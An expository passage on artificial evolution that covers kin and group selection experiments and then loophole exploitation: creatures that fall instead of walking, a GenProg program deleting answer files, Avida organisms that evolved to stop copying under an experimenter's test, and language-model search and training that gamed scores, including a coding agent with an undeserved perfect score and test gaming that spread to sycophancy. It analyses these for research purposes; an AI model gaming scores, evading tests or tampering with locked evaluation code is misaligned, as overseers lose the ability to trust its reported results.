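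Hamilton's rule can also be written as r > c/b. The researchers combined each of the five levels of relatedness with each of five ratios of cost to benefit (0.01, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1). In each of the resulting 25 treatments, they evolved 20 populations of 1,600 robots for 500 generations. A robot's score counted the items it kept and its share of what others gave away, but not the items it gave away itself.

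| Relatedness compared with c/b | Treatments | Food items shared at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 10 | Nearly all |
| Equal | 4 | About half on average, with wide differences between populations |
| Lower | 11 | Nearly none |

The robots in the first generation had random genomes and shared about half of their items. Altruism then spread where relatedness was higher than c/b and nearly vanished where it was lower. Mutation kept a few selfish robots in the altruistic populations and a few altruists in the selfish ones.

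The four treatments in the middle row are the most informative, because a loose tendency for relatives to share more could have produced the other two rows. Hamilton's rule predicts more specifically that selection has no effect when relatedness equals c/b, so each population should drift at random. In these four treatments, the average level of sharing did not differ significantly from its starting value of one half, and a standardised measure of the variation between populations was more than ten times as high as in the other treatments. The test is still fairly coarse, because the levels of relatedness were about 0.25 apart. When c/b was 0.5, for example, sharing was rare at a relatedness of 0.25 and common at 0.75, and only the drift at 0.5 suggests that the switch lay halfway between.

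Unrelated robots may actively avoid helping each other. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* describes a separate experiment with robots that foraged in pairs. Helping became common in all ten runs with clones as partners and very rare in all ten with unrelated partners. In a further test, partners were invisible, so a robot could help only by accident. Unrelated robots that could see their partners helped less often than robots that could not, which means they had evolved to avoid helping.

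### Honesty by degrees

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, reused the arena with food, poison and blue lights. They put robots in groups of eight, with room for six at the food, and evolved 30 populations for each of five relatedness values: 0, 0.25, 0.54, 0.75 and 1. The program always selected the best 20 per cent of individual robots. They did not set c or b, because the risk of losing a place at the food depended on how the robots behaved.

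The researchers measured reliability from 0 to 1 with almost the same information index as in their 2009 study. Reliability rose with relatedness across the 150 populations (correlation 0.58). Foraging performance rose too (correlation 0.64), but levelled off above a relatedness of 0.75. Relatedness had no significant effect on performance among robots that could not see blue light, so the advantage of related groups came from the signals.

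Honesty increased gradually with relatedness, whereas sharing in the food experiment had switched from rare to common. One likely reason is that how much a flash harmed the sender and helped other robots depended on how crowded the food was and how strongly the others responded, so no single threshold applied. The correlation between relatedness and honesty was 0.58, which accounts for only about a third of the variation between populations.

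Robots in related groups lit up more often near the food and less often elsewhere than robots in unrelated groups, but they did not use their lights more overall. Populations of clones that used more light scored higher (a correlation of 0.88), while unrelated populations that used more light scored lower (−0.49). Biologists often estimate the honesty of animal signals by counting them, but that method would have worked poorly in this arena.

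Unrelated robots that could see blue light foraged worse than those that could not, which bears on whether the robots deceived each other or only concealed information. Mitri and colleagues attribute the difference to concealment, but the robots that could not see the light could not use the concealed information either, so its loss cannot explain why they did better. Either the light sometimes misled the robots that saw it, or mutations gave some of them harmful responses to it, as may also have happened in the 2007 experiment.

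### Costly genes that overlapped with vital ones

The persistence of cooperation in a population does not prove that rb exceeds c there, as an experiment in Aevol shows. Aevol simulates digital organisms with genomes modelled on those of bacteria. In *Genetic Architecture Promotes the Evolution and Maintenance of Cooperation*, Frénoy, Taddei and Misevic (2013) studied organisms with two kinds of genes. Metabolic genes improve the organism's own chances of reproducing. Secretion genes make it release a public good, a substance that spreads across the grid and benefits every organism it reaches, but releasing it lowers the organism's own chances of reproducing.

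The researchers first bred 50 strong cooperators under a scoring rule that directly rewarded organisms for secreting a substance. Then they made the substance a public good that put its producers at a disadvantage, and let evolution continue. Cheaters, which benefit from the substance without producing it, soon spread, and secretion fell sharply in every population. Although all the ancestors had secreted similar amounts, the descendants of some stopped secreting entirely, while the descendants of others consistently kept secreting at a low level.

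The arrangement of the genes explained the difference. An Aevol genome is a string of zeros and ones that the program reads in threes, so two genes can use the same digits if the program starts reading them at different points. For example, the program reads the string 011010110 as 011, 010, 110 if it starts at the first digit, and as 110, 101 if it starts at the second. Changing the fourth digit from 0 to 1 alters both readings. When a secretion gene overlaps with a metabolic gene this way, a mutation that stops secretion is likely to damage metabolism too, and the resulting cheater leaves few descendants. Secretion genes that shared a promoter (the stretch of genome that switches genes on) with a metabolic gene had similar protection.

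Lehman and colleagues report that Frénoy, then a master's student, found the overlaps by looking through the genomes himself. He thought they were an uninteresting artefact of the software until colleagues told him that genes overlap in nature too.

Such links also evolved without the artificial first stage. When secretion evolved from scratch at a high cost, its genes were more entangled with metabolic genes than metabolic genes were with each other, but this did not happen at a low cost. The protection may be temporary, however. In *Pleiotropy, cooperation, and the social evolution of genetic architecture*, dos Santos, Ghoul and West (2018) found in mathematical models and simulations that such a link stabilises cooperation only if evolution cannot break it. Otherwise, selection can favour mutants that keep the private benefit and stop cooperating.

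In the Aevol populations, some secretion survived because losing it would have damaged something else. An evolved robot may likewise have a tendency that never helped it or no longer does. To find out whether a tendency is useful, an experimenter has to remove it without disturbing anything else and compare the robot's scores with and without it.

### Selecting hens by the cage

Selection can favor helping a companion when the two are related, or when whole groups are selected together. Laying hens are a practical example of group selection, because they peck their cage-mates, sometimes to death, and farmers trim their beaks to limit the damage. Suppose that each hen in a peaceful cage of nine lays 220 eggs a year. If one hen drives the others from the feed, she lays 20 more, but each of her eight companions lays 10 fewer. A breeder who selects individual hens by egg count will choose her,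 but one who selects whole cages will reject hers, because it produces 60 fewer eggs than a peaceful cage.

*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports an experiment on White Leghorns that began in 1982. Muir housed the daughters of each cock together in a cage and selected or rejected them as a group. The figures below cover one year of laying.

| Measure | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
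|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Egg mass per hen | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. Better survival also accounts for most of the extra eggs, since the hens lived twice as long but laid only about a third more per day. By generation 6, their death rate was about the same as that of unselected hens that lived alone (9.1 per cent), with no cage-mates to peck them. Muir suggests that breeding of this kind may make beak-trimming unnecessary.

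His comparison hens were unselected, so these figures do not show what selecting individual birds would have done in the same cages. *MULTILEVEL SELECTION WITH KIN AND NON-KIN GROUPS, EXPERIMENTAL RESULTS WITH JAPANESE QUAIL* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) reports that individual selection from the same base population made survival worse. The individually selected hens pecked each other's feathers extensively, and more of them died from pecking and cannibalism. The group-selected hens had nearly perfect plumage.

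The history of a commercial hen line provides similar evidence. According to *The Impact of Early-Life Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress*, more than 20 years of selection raised the line's egg production, while deaths from aggression and related pecking rose about tenfold among hens with untrimmed beaks. One line's history cannot establish the cause, but it shows how selecting for egg production may also increase aggression.

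Muir caged related hens together and selected them by cage, so his experiment cannot separate the effects of relatedness and group selection. Selection by group can work even when the groups are not made up of kin. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* describes an experiment in which the experimenter formed groups of flour beetles at random. Selecting whole groups changed their population size, but selecting individual beetles did not.

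The quail experiment by Muir and colleagues varied relatedness instead. They bred two lines for body weight at 43 days, with 16 birds to a cage. Cage-mates all had the same father in one line and all had different fathers in the other. In both lines, the researchers used the same formula to estimate each bird's genetic value from its own weight and those of its relatives, and they gave birds that died a weight of zero. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per hatch in the family-housed line and 0.13 grams in the other. The smaller gain had a margin of error of 0.40 grams, so it may have been zero and the tenfold ratio is not precise, but the difference between the lines is clear. In the later hatches, fighting and cannibalism killed 6.6 per cent of the family-housed birds and 8.5 per cent of the others.

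Housing mattered because the formula counted relatives. When a bird injured a cage-mate from its own family, it lowered the family's record and so its own chance of breeding. In the mixed cages, the injury counted against another family. A breeder can therefore switch from rewarding aggression to penalising it by housing families together, without changing the trait or the formula. A breeder who mixes families for convenience can just as easily start rewarding aggression by accident.

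### Did the experimenters build in the result?

A sceptic can object that the result may show only that the program worked. Waibel and colleagues chose the values of c and b, made relatives by cloning, and gave every controller an output for sharing. With their scoring formula, sharing has to spread once the threshold is passed. The researchers acknowledge part of this, noting that they designed the value of a gift not to depend on how many other robots also gave. In nature, several helpers together often achieve more or less than the sum of their separate efforts, which is a major reason why biologists struggle to measure b and c.

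But the rule could have failed here, because applications of it usually also assume that selection is weak and that genes have separate effects, and neither was true of these robots. Waibel and colleagues checked this by mutating thousands of evolved robots. In about 59 per cent of cases, the effect of one mutation depended on whether the robot had another. In more than 40 per cent, a single mutation changed foraging performance by over a quarter. Some mutations changed both foraging and sharing, so selection for good foragers could have raised or lowered sharing as a side effect, much as metabolic genes protected secretion in Aevol. The switch still came where Hamilton's rule predicted. The experiment therefore tests whether complicated genetics upsets the rule, but not whether real payoffs are as simple as the ones in the experiment.

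Animals provide evidence that does not depend on payoffs chosen by an experimenter. For example, no experimenter sets how many eggs a hen loses when she is pecked. In the wild, Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, found that helping to feed others' chicks lowers a bird's own survival. Most field studies that estimate the terms of Hamilton's rule find that the benefit to relatives outweighs such losses to the helper.

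The objection also has less force for designed selection, where someone always sets at least some of the payoffs. The robot experiments cannot show how common altruism is in nature, but they do show that robots with the same bodies and the same task can evolve either sharing or selfishness, depending on which robots are grouped together and how much a gift is worth.

A more serious limitation is that the groups never met. Hens could not peck birds in other cages, and each group of robots had its own arena. The groups still competed for places in the next generation, so if they had shared a space, a robot could have gained by harming members of another group. Breeding that produces cooperation within groups might therefore also produce hostility between them, but these experiments could not have detected it.

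## High scores without the intended behaviour

Muir wanted hens that could survive in shared cages, and he got them by selecting whole cages. Breeders of simulated creatures and computer programs have often chosen a score that seemed to measure walking, jumping or sorting, only to get high scorers that didn't do the intended task. Loophole exploitation means scoring well in a way the designer did not intend. Lehman and colleagues, who asked researchers in the field for anecdotes, think that selecting for something other than what they intended is probably the most common surprise in digital evolution.

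Some surprising high scores involve no loophole. The table sorts the cases by whether the behaviour would still earn its score in a simulator without errors and whether the designer would accept it as a solution.

| Source of the surprise | Example | Works without simulator errors? | Acceptable to the designer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score measures the wrong thing | A tall creature scores for speed by falling over | Yes | No |
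| The simulator has a flaw | A creature swims on energy from calculation errors | No | No |
| The solution is valid but unexpected | A robot arm with a dead motor turns by swinging its elbow | Yes | Yes |

### Falling instead of walking

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures built from connected blocks, along with the small neural networks that moved their joints. He wanted them to walk, so he scored each one on its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid, and fell over when the simulation started. Some somersaulted as they landed, which carried them further.

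Taller creatures scored higher because they moved further when they fell. If a rigid pole topples about its foot without sliding, its midpoint moves sideways by half the pole's height. Over ten seconds, a 2-metre pole therefore averages 0.1 metres per second and a 20-metre pole averages 1. Each small increase in height raises the score a little, whereas a creature with half of a walking movement may not move forward at all. Sims prevented this by giving each creature time to collapse before he began measuring its speed.

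Peter Krcah later tried to breed creatures that jumped. He first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Typical creatures were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but some runs produced tall towers that scored well by standing still. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started lowest, so a motionless tower earned nothing.

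Some creatures then scored nearly ten times as high as before, again without jumping. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. At the start, it kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, so the foot swung high into the air. The new score had ruled out standing still, but a tall creature could still score well by turning upside down.

### Passing the tests

GenProg uses evolution to repair faulty software. It mutates a program's code and favours the variants that pass the most tests. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers that could be out of order. In another project, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and programs evolved that slept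 forever.

A third GenProg experiment compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores although they were plainly broken. A mutation had made one program delete the answer files when it ran, and the scoring code gave full marks when it found no files. The other programs got full marks too, so the deletion gave that program no advantage over them, and selection had not favoured it.

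Selection did favour the loophole in an experiment on learning by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune. Their simulated agents met a series of edible and poisonous objects and were rewarded or punished for eating them. The researchers reshuffled which objects were edible in every generation, so that agents would have to learn during their lives to succeed. Yet the best networks had almost no internal connections and ignored most of what they sensed. The program always alternated food and poison, so the networks could succeed by eating one item and refusing the next. The researchers solved the problem by randomising the order, so that strict alternation would be right only half of the time.

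### Broken physics and legitimate surprises

Sims also bred swimmers, and some scored well because of a flaw in the simulator. It calculated motion in small steps, and the errors grew when a body part moved quickly. Creatures that twitched small parts of their bodies gained energy from these errors and sped through the water. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, with a score that penalised mechanical stress. Some solutions applied a force so large that it exceeded the largest number the program could store, and the stored value rolled over to zero, so the landing was scored as perfectly gentle.

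A simulator fault can also lead to a valid solution. Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving controllers for a simulated robot arm when evolution began taking five times as long. A change to the simulator had accidentally disabled the arm's main motor. The arm still reached its targets by turning its elbow away slowly and whipping it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round.

### The Q\*bert agent that kept jumping to its death

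In the Atari game Q\*bert, a character hops between platforms while enemies chase it. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained networks to play it with an evolution strategy, a form of artificial evolution that repeatedly improves a single parent. In each generation, their program made 798 randomly altered copies of the parent network, which had about 1.7 million adjustable numbers, scored each copy by the points it earned, and combined the 50 best into the next parent.

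One network earned some points in the usual way and then made no further progress towards completing the level. Its character waited until an enemy was right beside it and jumped off the platform. The enemy followed and died too, and its death earned points. The character then returned and repeated this over and over.

Published accounts differ on whether the character lost a life by jumping. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that it did, but that killing the enemy brought enough points for an extra life, which would mean that the game followed its normal rules and the score measured the wrong thing. Lehman and colleagues, who include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, attribute the behaviour to a known bug that kept the game from counting the jump as a lost life. On both accounts, the character could keep jumping without running out of lives.

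The case is a counterexample to the claim that selection always produces self-preservation, in the sense of a tendency to avoid one's own death. The program copied networks rather than characters, and it discarded a network for scoring low, not for letting its character die. Chrabaszcz and colleagues had deliberately let each test game continue through several lives. If they had ended each game at the first death, the jump could have earned its points only once, and a network that kept its character alive would probably have scored higher.

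The agent did preserve something, because it never ran out of lives and could keep scoring, and so did the robot that returned to its nest to recharge. But saying that they preserved something is a weaker claim than the original one.

Self-protection may fail to evolve even where death ends the scoring. In the Atari game Seaquest, most runs of the evolution strategies produced an agent that dived to the bottom of the sea and shot left and right until it ran out of oxygen. Chrabaszcz and colleagues suggest that this routine scored so far above random play that evolution could not easily move on to a better one.

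### What selection favoured in these agents

These agents descended from high scorers in one test. They had no information about what the designer wanted, so selection could not favour going against it. Sims's creatures tended to topple, and the Q\*bert network tended to jump when an enemy was close. Krcah's motionless towers had a shape but no behaviour. A drive to cheat would require an agent to respond to the difference between the score and its purpose. Even self-copying programs that "played dead" during an experimenter's tests responded to the inputs they received there, not to the tests' purpose.

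Whether a behaviour counts as cheating can depend entirely on the designer's purpose. In one experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper and expected the arm only to push a box. Instead, evolution produced controllers that struck the box in a way that forced the gripper open, and the arm then carried the box. This spoils a study of pushing, but an engineer who wants robots to cope with damage would welcome it, even though selection works the same way for both purposes.

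The simplest explanation of loophole exploitation is that selection settles on the first high-scoring behaviour that mutation produces. Suppose that one random genome in a thousand makes a creature that scores well by falling, one in a million makes a walker, and each generation contains 300 new random genomes. The first high-scoring faller would appear after about three generations and the first walker after about 3,300. By then, the fallers' descendants would fill the population, and a clumsy early walker would have to outscore them.

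Robots built by Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici show the same effect without any loophole. Like the lamp robots, they had two wheels and two light sensors, and evolution set the connections between them. The researchers expected the robots to steer steadily towards the light, but many reached it by spinning along a looping path. A large share of the possible genomes produces useful spinning, while steady steering needs a delicate balance. Spinning also kept working at high motor speeds, where steady steering failed. A surprising behaviour, welcome or not, may therefore have evolved because it was easy to find.

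### When a language model proposes the mutations

Mutation in these experiments was blind, but in much recent evolutionary search over AI programs, a language model proposes the changes. The search therefore most easily reaches solutions that the model tends to suggest. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system for evolving programs, works this way. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used it for mathematics, calls reward hacking, the usual machine learning term for loophole exploitation, "a frequent failure pattern". One user reported that the system had created a new type of list and changed what its "length" meant. An AI critic checked each experiment for known loopholes before the search began. It caught many common ones, but others emerged during the search.

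In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues reported a similar case in a system whose coding agents rewrite their own code. One agent earned a perfect score without solving the problem the score was meant to measure.

Some of these cases have a simpler explanation than a general tendency to exploit loopholes, which a language model could have and blind mutation lacks. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that decide which parts of a language model's working memory to keep when space runs short. The evaluator did not check that the number of items kept matched the space available, and the search found a program that exploited this. Later, another program gained its score through a change to code that was supposed to be locked. The software did not enforce the lock, and the default instructions to the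 language model did not mention it, so the change is little evidence that the model has a drive to cheat.

A single exploit can also take over an evolving population. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a program with an inflated score may become the parent of most later programs, making the rest of the search almost useless. In the paper's system, Vesper, a separate AI agent inspects each program, and suspected exploits are barred from becoming parents. This stops selection from favouring the exploits the agent detects, but any it misses can still spread.

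### Evolution strategies and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, the more common way to train AI systems on a score, makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, compared it with an evolution strategy for training a language model to give shorter answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. For "Name one primary color", the shortest correct answer was "Red", so any three characters earned the maximum reward.

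Reinforcement learning sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols when the penalty for drifting from the original model was small or absent. A larger penalty prevented this. The evolution strategy had no such penalty and reached similar rewards, but Qiu and colleagues saw no reward hacking in its runs. Their explanation is that an evolution strategy improves a group of similar models together, and a model that exploits a loophole usually has few high-scoring neighbours.

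Suppose one model scores 100 through a loophole, but only one in 30 slightly altered copies can still use it and the rest score 10. The copies then average 13. An evolution strategy, which optimises the average score of such copies, would favour a model that scores 60 without the loophole and whose copies average 55. Qiu and colleagues present the underlying mechanism as a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence. Even if it is right, it protects only against narrow loopholes. Slightly altered copies of the tall creature still fall over, so they score well too. An evolution strategy also produced the Q\*bert agent, so the method can still find loopholes.

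Two studies compared reinforcement learning with the evolution of prompts, the written instructions given to a language model. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built simulated versions of 32 real regulations, with the historical fixes for their loopholes removed. They rewarded a model for good outcomes under these rules without telling it to look for loopholes. The table compares the two methods over the same number of attempts. Precision is the share of discovered strategies that matched a known loophole.

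| Method | Known loopholes rediscovered | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% |
| Evolution of prompts | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| One large batch of attempts, with no feedback | 53.75% | 84.34% |

Evolution found no more of the loopholes than simple repeated sampling, which suggests that many of them were easy to reach from the start. Reinforcement learning found somewhat more, and fewer of its strategies missed the known loopholes.

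In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) used three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. Evolved prompts also led the model to exploit the flaws, but they tended to earn less reward than reinforcement learning, and in two of the tasks no prompt fully matched it. One reason may be that the language models proposing new prompts seemed biased against suggesting exploits. When the researchers asked for exploits, the final reward rose significantly in at least one task. Random mutation has no such bias, so results from evolved robots may not predict how often a search guided by language models ends in a loophole.

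These comparisons do not show that either method is generally safer. Qiu and colleagues used an evolution strategy to alter the model itself, while the other two studies evolved only a model's instructions. The outcome also depended on how narrow the loophole was and on what generated the variants.

### A transfer test for a tendency to exploit

More worryingly, repeated success with loopholes may create a general tendency to look for them. To test this, an experimenter could evolve one set of populations in ten simulated worlds, each with a different loophole, and a second set in the same worlds with the loopholes closed. Both sets would then enter an eleventh world with a new kind of loophole and an intended solution that earned the same score and was equally hard to find. At first, there would be no further selection in this world.

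Both sets of agents should use the new loophole about equally often if selection only picks out the easiest behaviour in each world, but the first set should use it more if selection has bred a general tendency to exploit loopholes. The loophole and the intended solution need to score equally, because an agent that sought high scores by any means would use a higher-scoring loophole without preferring loopholes in themselves. The experimenter could test for such score-seeking separately by changing which solution scored higher, letting the agents detect the change, and watching whether they switched.

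Simple evolved agents would probably show no general tendency, since their tricks often fail after much smaller changes. Another Q\*bert network exploited a bug to score nearly a million, when the previous record was about 24,000. But Chrabaszcz and colleagues report that the same network scored low in 22 of 30 test games that differed only in their starting conditions. Lehman and colleagues describe a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved to tell two signals apart. It worked only at the temperature of his laboratory and relied on quirks of one chip.

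Language models trained by reinforcement learning can carry reward hacking from one task to another. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model to game coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2 to 58.7 per cent, although nothing had rewarded sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of gaming coding tests from 4.2 to 28.3 per cent. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that reward hacking learned in a small test environment carried over to other coding tasks, though less often to harder ones. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes further cases, including models that moved from low-stakes exploits to new ones and sometimes to broader misbehaviour.

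These results are good evidence that exploitation can become general in a language model, but they do not show that selection creates the tendency from nothing. A language model's earlier training text includes a great deal about cheating and flattery, so this training may strengthen an existing pattern that links them. The lamp robots started from random numbers, so they had no such pattern.

The variety of training tasks may also matter. *Physics of RL* argues from a simple mathematical model that more diverse training makes general reward-seeking more likely, because a habit that suits one task gets little reward in the others. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Most of the evolved creatures faced a single task, where a trick specific to that task was enough, so their lack of a general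 tendency is weak evidence about agents trained on thousands of tasks.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether coding skill transferred to new problems in agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine. The best agent evolved on one set of programming problems solved 28.9 per cent of a different set, compared with 14.2 per cent for the original agent. To test exploitation in the same way, researchers could give the agent with the undeserved perfect score a new task with a different scoring flaw, and compare it with a relative that had never used a loophole.

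## Self-replicating programs that evolved parasitism and evasion

In the experiments described so far, a separate program chose the parents and copied their genomes. Programs in Tierra and Avida have to copy themselves and become common by doing so, which makes these two worlds better places to look for a drive to survive that nobody wrote into a score. Programs in Tierra evolved to use each other's code, and programs in Avida evolved to get past a test an experimenter had set up to remove them.

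### How a program lives and dies in Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer with memory for 60,000 instructions, to study evolution in machine code. He used a simulated machine partly for safety, because evolving programs that ran directly on real computers might spread like viruses (Ray 1991, *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*).

Ray started each run with one program that he had written. This ancestor is 80 instructions long and does nothing except copy itself. It finds the markers at its beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves a block of memory of that length and copies itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then gets its own processor, and the parent starts on the next copy.

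The system runs each processor briefly in turn. It flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so the ancestor miscopies itself roughly once in every 12 to 31 attempts. Stored programs also mutate, at a lower rate, and no program can last forever. When the memory is about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs from the front of a queue, which new programs join at the back. Programs that make errors move forward sooner, so the reaper mostly removes old or faulty programs.

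A program can write only to its own memory and to the block it has reserved, but it can read and run the instructions of any other program. Ray designed that rule, along with the ancestor, the time slices, the error rates and the reaper. He wrote no rule that favoured borrowing a neighbour's code or resisting it. Ray says the programs "invent their own fitness functions", meaning that a program's success came to depend on which other programs were nearby.

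### From parasites to cheaters

Programs in Tierra locate code by matching patterns instead of using numbered addresses. To run its copying routine, the ancestor specifies the pattern 0011, and the system searches outwards for the nearest complementary pattern, 1100, which marks the start of the routine. A single flipped bit can turn that marker into 1110, which marks the end of the program. An offspring with this mutation measures its own length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and copies only those 45.

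The resulting 45-instruction program, Tierra's first kind of parasite, has no copying routine. When it calls for one, the search continues into a neighbouring program, and the parasite's processor runs the neighbour's routine to copy the parasite. The parasite does not directly harm its host, because the host keeps its own processor and memory, but the two compete for space.

The parasite reproduces faster because it has less to copy. The ancestor needs 813 steps for each copy after its first, so a program of 45 instructions should need roughly 460. The parasite can therefore make about 16 copies while the ancestor makes nine. This assumes that every program gets the same slice of processor time. If slices grow in proportion to length, the ancestor gets 80 steps for every 45 the parasite gets, and the advantage disappears. Ray could set this rule either way, and he studied the ecology of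 parasites in communities where the rule favoured small programs. When he made it favour large ones, one run produced genomes of more than 23,000 instructions.

Parasites also need hosts within reach, usually 200 to 400 instructions away. When parasites crowd out the hosts, the parasites' calls fail, and each failure counts as an error that moves the parasite towards the front of the reaper's queue. The hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles.

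Some programs of 79 instructions evolved resistance to parasites. When Ray placed a parasite between two of them, the parasite copied itself for a while and then died out, although it could coexist with the ancestor indefinitely. A 51-instruction parasite later overcame this resistance, but 14 other parasites of the same length could not.

Hyper-parasites exploited the parasites that borrowed their copying code, and the parasites died out. A copying routine normally returns control to the program that called it, but a hyper-parasite's routine keeps control and loads the hyper-parasite's own location and length into the parasite's processor, which from then on copies the hyper-parasite. Ray (1996) illustrates in *hyper-parasites* how a hyper-parasite can use its own processor and a captured one to make two copies at once.

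This left a population of close relatives, in which cooperators 61 instructions long evolved. Before making a new copy, a cooperator jumps to a pattern at the tail of the program just before it in memory, and its processor continues from there into the cooperator's own first instruction. This lets the cooperator use shorter markers, but it can copy itself only if a similar program lies next to it. Ray links this cooperation to high relatedness. Hamilton's rule is hardly needed to explain it, however, because a program seems to lose almost nothing when a neighbour's processor passes over its tail. Relatedness probably mattered because close relatives carried the right pattern in the right place.

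Cheaters then exploited the jumps. A cheater only 27 instructions long sat between two cooperators, caught the processor as it passed and made it copy the cheater.

According to Lehman and colleagues, Ray had expected to spend perhaps years adjusting Tierra, but complex ecologies appeared the first time it ran without crashing. So exploitation evolves easily where programs can run each other's code. These programs could not destroy each other's code, though, because Tierra restricted where they could write.

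### The Avida organisms that "played dead"

Ofria and Wilke's *Avida* describes a platform for experiments on self-replicating programs that gives the researcher much more control. Avida's programs, usually called organisms, live on a grid, and each has private memory. They too descend from a hand-written ancestor, which copies its genome in a loop and then splits. When the grid is full, each new organism replaces an existing one.

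Avida also grants extra processor time to organisms that perform certain calculations on numbers it supplies. The lab book for Avida-ED, a teaching version, defines fitness as the rate at which an organism gains energy divided by the energy it needs to produce an offspring. If a task doubles the rate of energy gain but its extra code raises the energy needed per offspring by 20 per cent, fitness rises by two thirds. Avida's designers chose which calculations to reward, but an organism still has to copy itself.

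Charles Ofria wanted to know how organisms adapt to high mutation rates. They can become less vulnerable to mutations, but they can also copy themselves faster by performing more tasks. To study the first effect alone, he tried to block the second. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent did, the system removed it.

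Copying rates stayed level at first, as Ofria expected, but later began to rise. He discovered that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those numbers, so they seemed not to replicate in the test. In the main environment, they copied themselves faster than their ancestors.

Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs, drawn from the same distribution as those in the main environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose, because organisms evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test.

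An example with invented numbers shows how this can help an organism spread. Suppose an ordinary organism makes 100 copies in a certain period. One that always performs the task would make 200, but the system would remove it as soon as it arose. One that performs the task half of the time makes 150. If 40 per cent of these copies carry new mutations, the system tests those 60 and removes about 30, leaving 120, which is still more than the ordinary organism's 100. If every copy carried a new mutation, the system would test all 150 and leave only 75, and the part-time performers would die out. In this example, evasion helps only if fewer than two thirds of the copies are tested.

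The successful fix tracked copying rates along each line of descent and removed, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. An organism could no longer gain by copying slowly in a test and quickly elsewhere, because the system now measured copying in the population itself. Lehman and colleagues report this as an anecdote and don't say how many populations evolved either trick, so it is good evidence that such evasion can evolve, but not that it usually does.

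### Lineages that stopped changing

Lehman and colleagues describe two further results that went against the designers' aims, even though there was no test to evade. The first is code bloat. When researchers evolved ordinary computer programs, the programs kept growing until they took so long to run that evolution became extremely slow. The researchers could delete much of the code without changing what the programs did.

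Useless code can spread because mutations hit it instead of working code. Suppose a program has 20 working instructions and each offspring gets one random change. Without any junk, every change hits a working instruction. Adding 80 junk instructions cuts that to one change in five, so 80 per cent of offspring work exactly as their parent did. Most changes to working code are harmful, so the bloated program leaves more successful descendants, although it is no better at its task. This protection depends on how the designer applies mutations. In Tierra, the number of copying errors rises with length, so junk would not shield the working code, and copying it would take time.

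In the second result, researchers let the mutation rate evolve, hoping to improve the search, but the rate fell to zero. Suppose that among 100 mutated offspring, 30 are worse than their parent and one is better, while all 100 offspring of a non-mutating parent are as good as it was. The non-mutating lineage starts the next generation ahead, and it can fill the population before the mutating one accumulates enough rare improvements to overtake it. The population eventually stops adapting. Lehman and colleagues add that this happens only when selection is forced to focus on short-term improvement.

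The bloated programs did nothing to block mutations, and in the second experiment a low number simply outlasted higher ones, though an observer might see a drive to resist change in both cases.

### Replicators that nobody wrote

Ray and the designers of Avida supplied the first replicator, but in *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started without one. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each, written in a modified version of a very simple programming language. The system repeatedly joined two programs end to end, let the combined program run and rewrite itself, and then split it in two. The researchers did not score the programs, yet self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, and about as often with mutation turned off.

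Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and each other. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a team that includes two of the earlier authors, revised this conclusion in *BFF*. They developed a way to detect a replicator directly, instead of waiting for it to take over, and could compare the soup with plain random sampling.

| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
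|---|---|
| Programs interacting in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the soup writes before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
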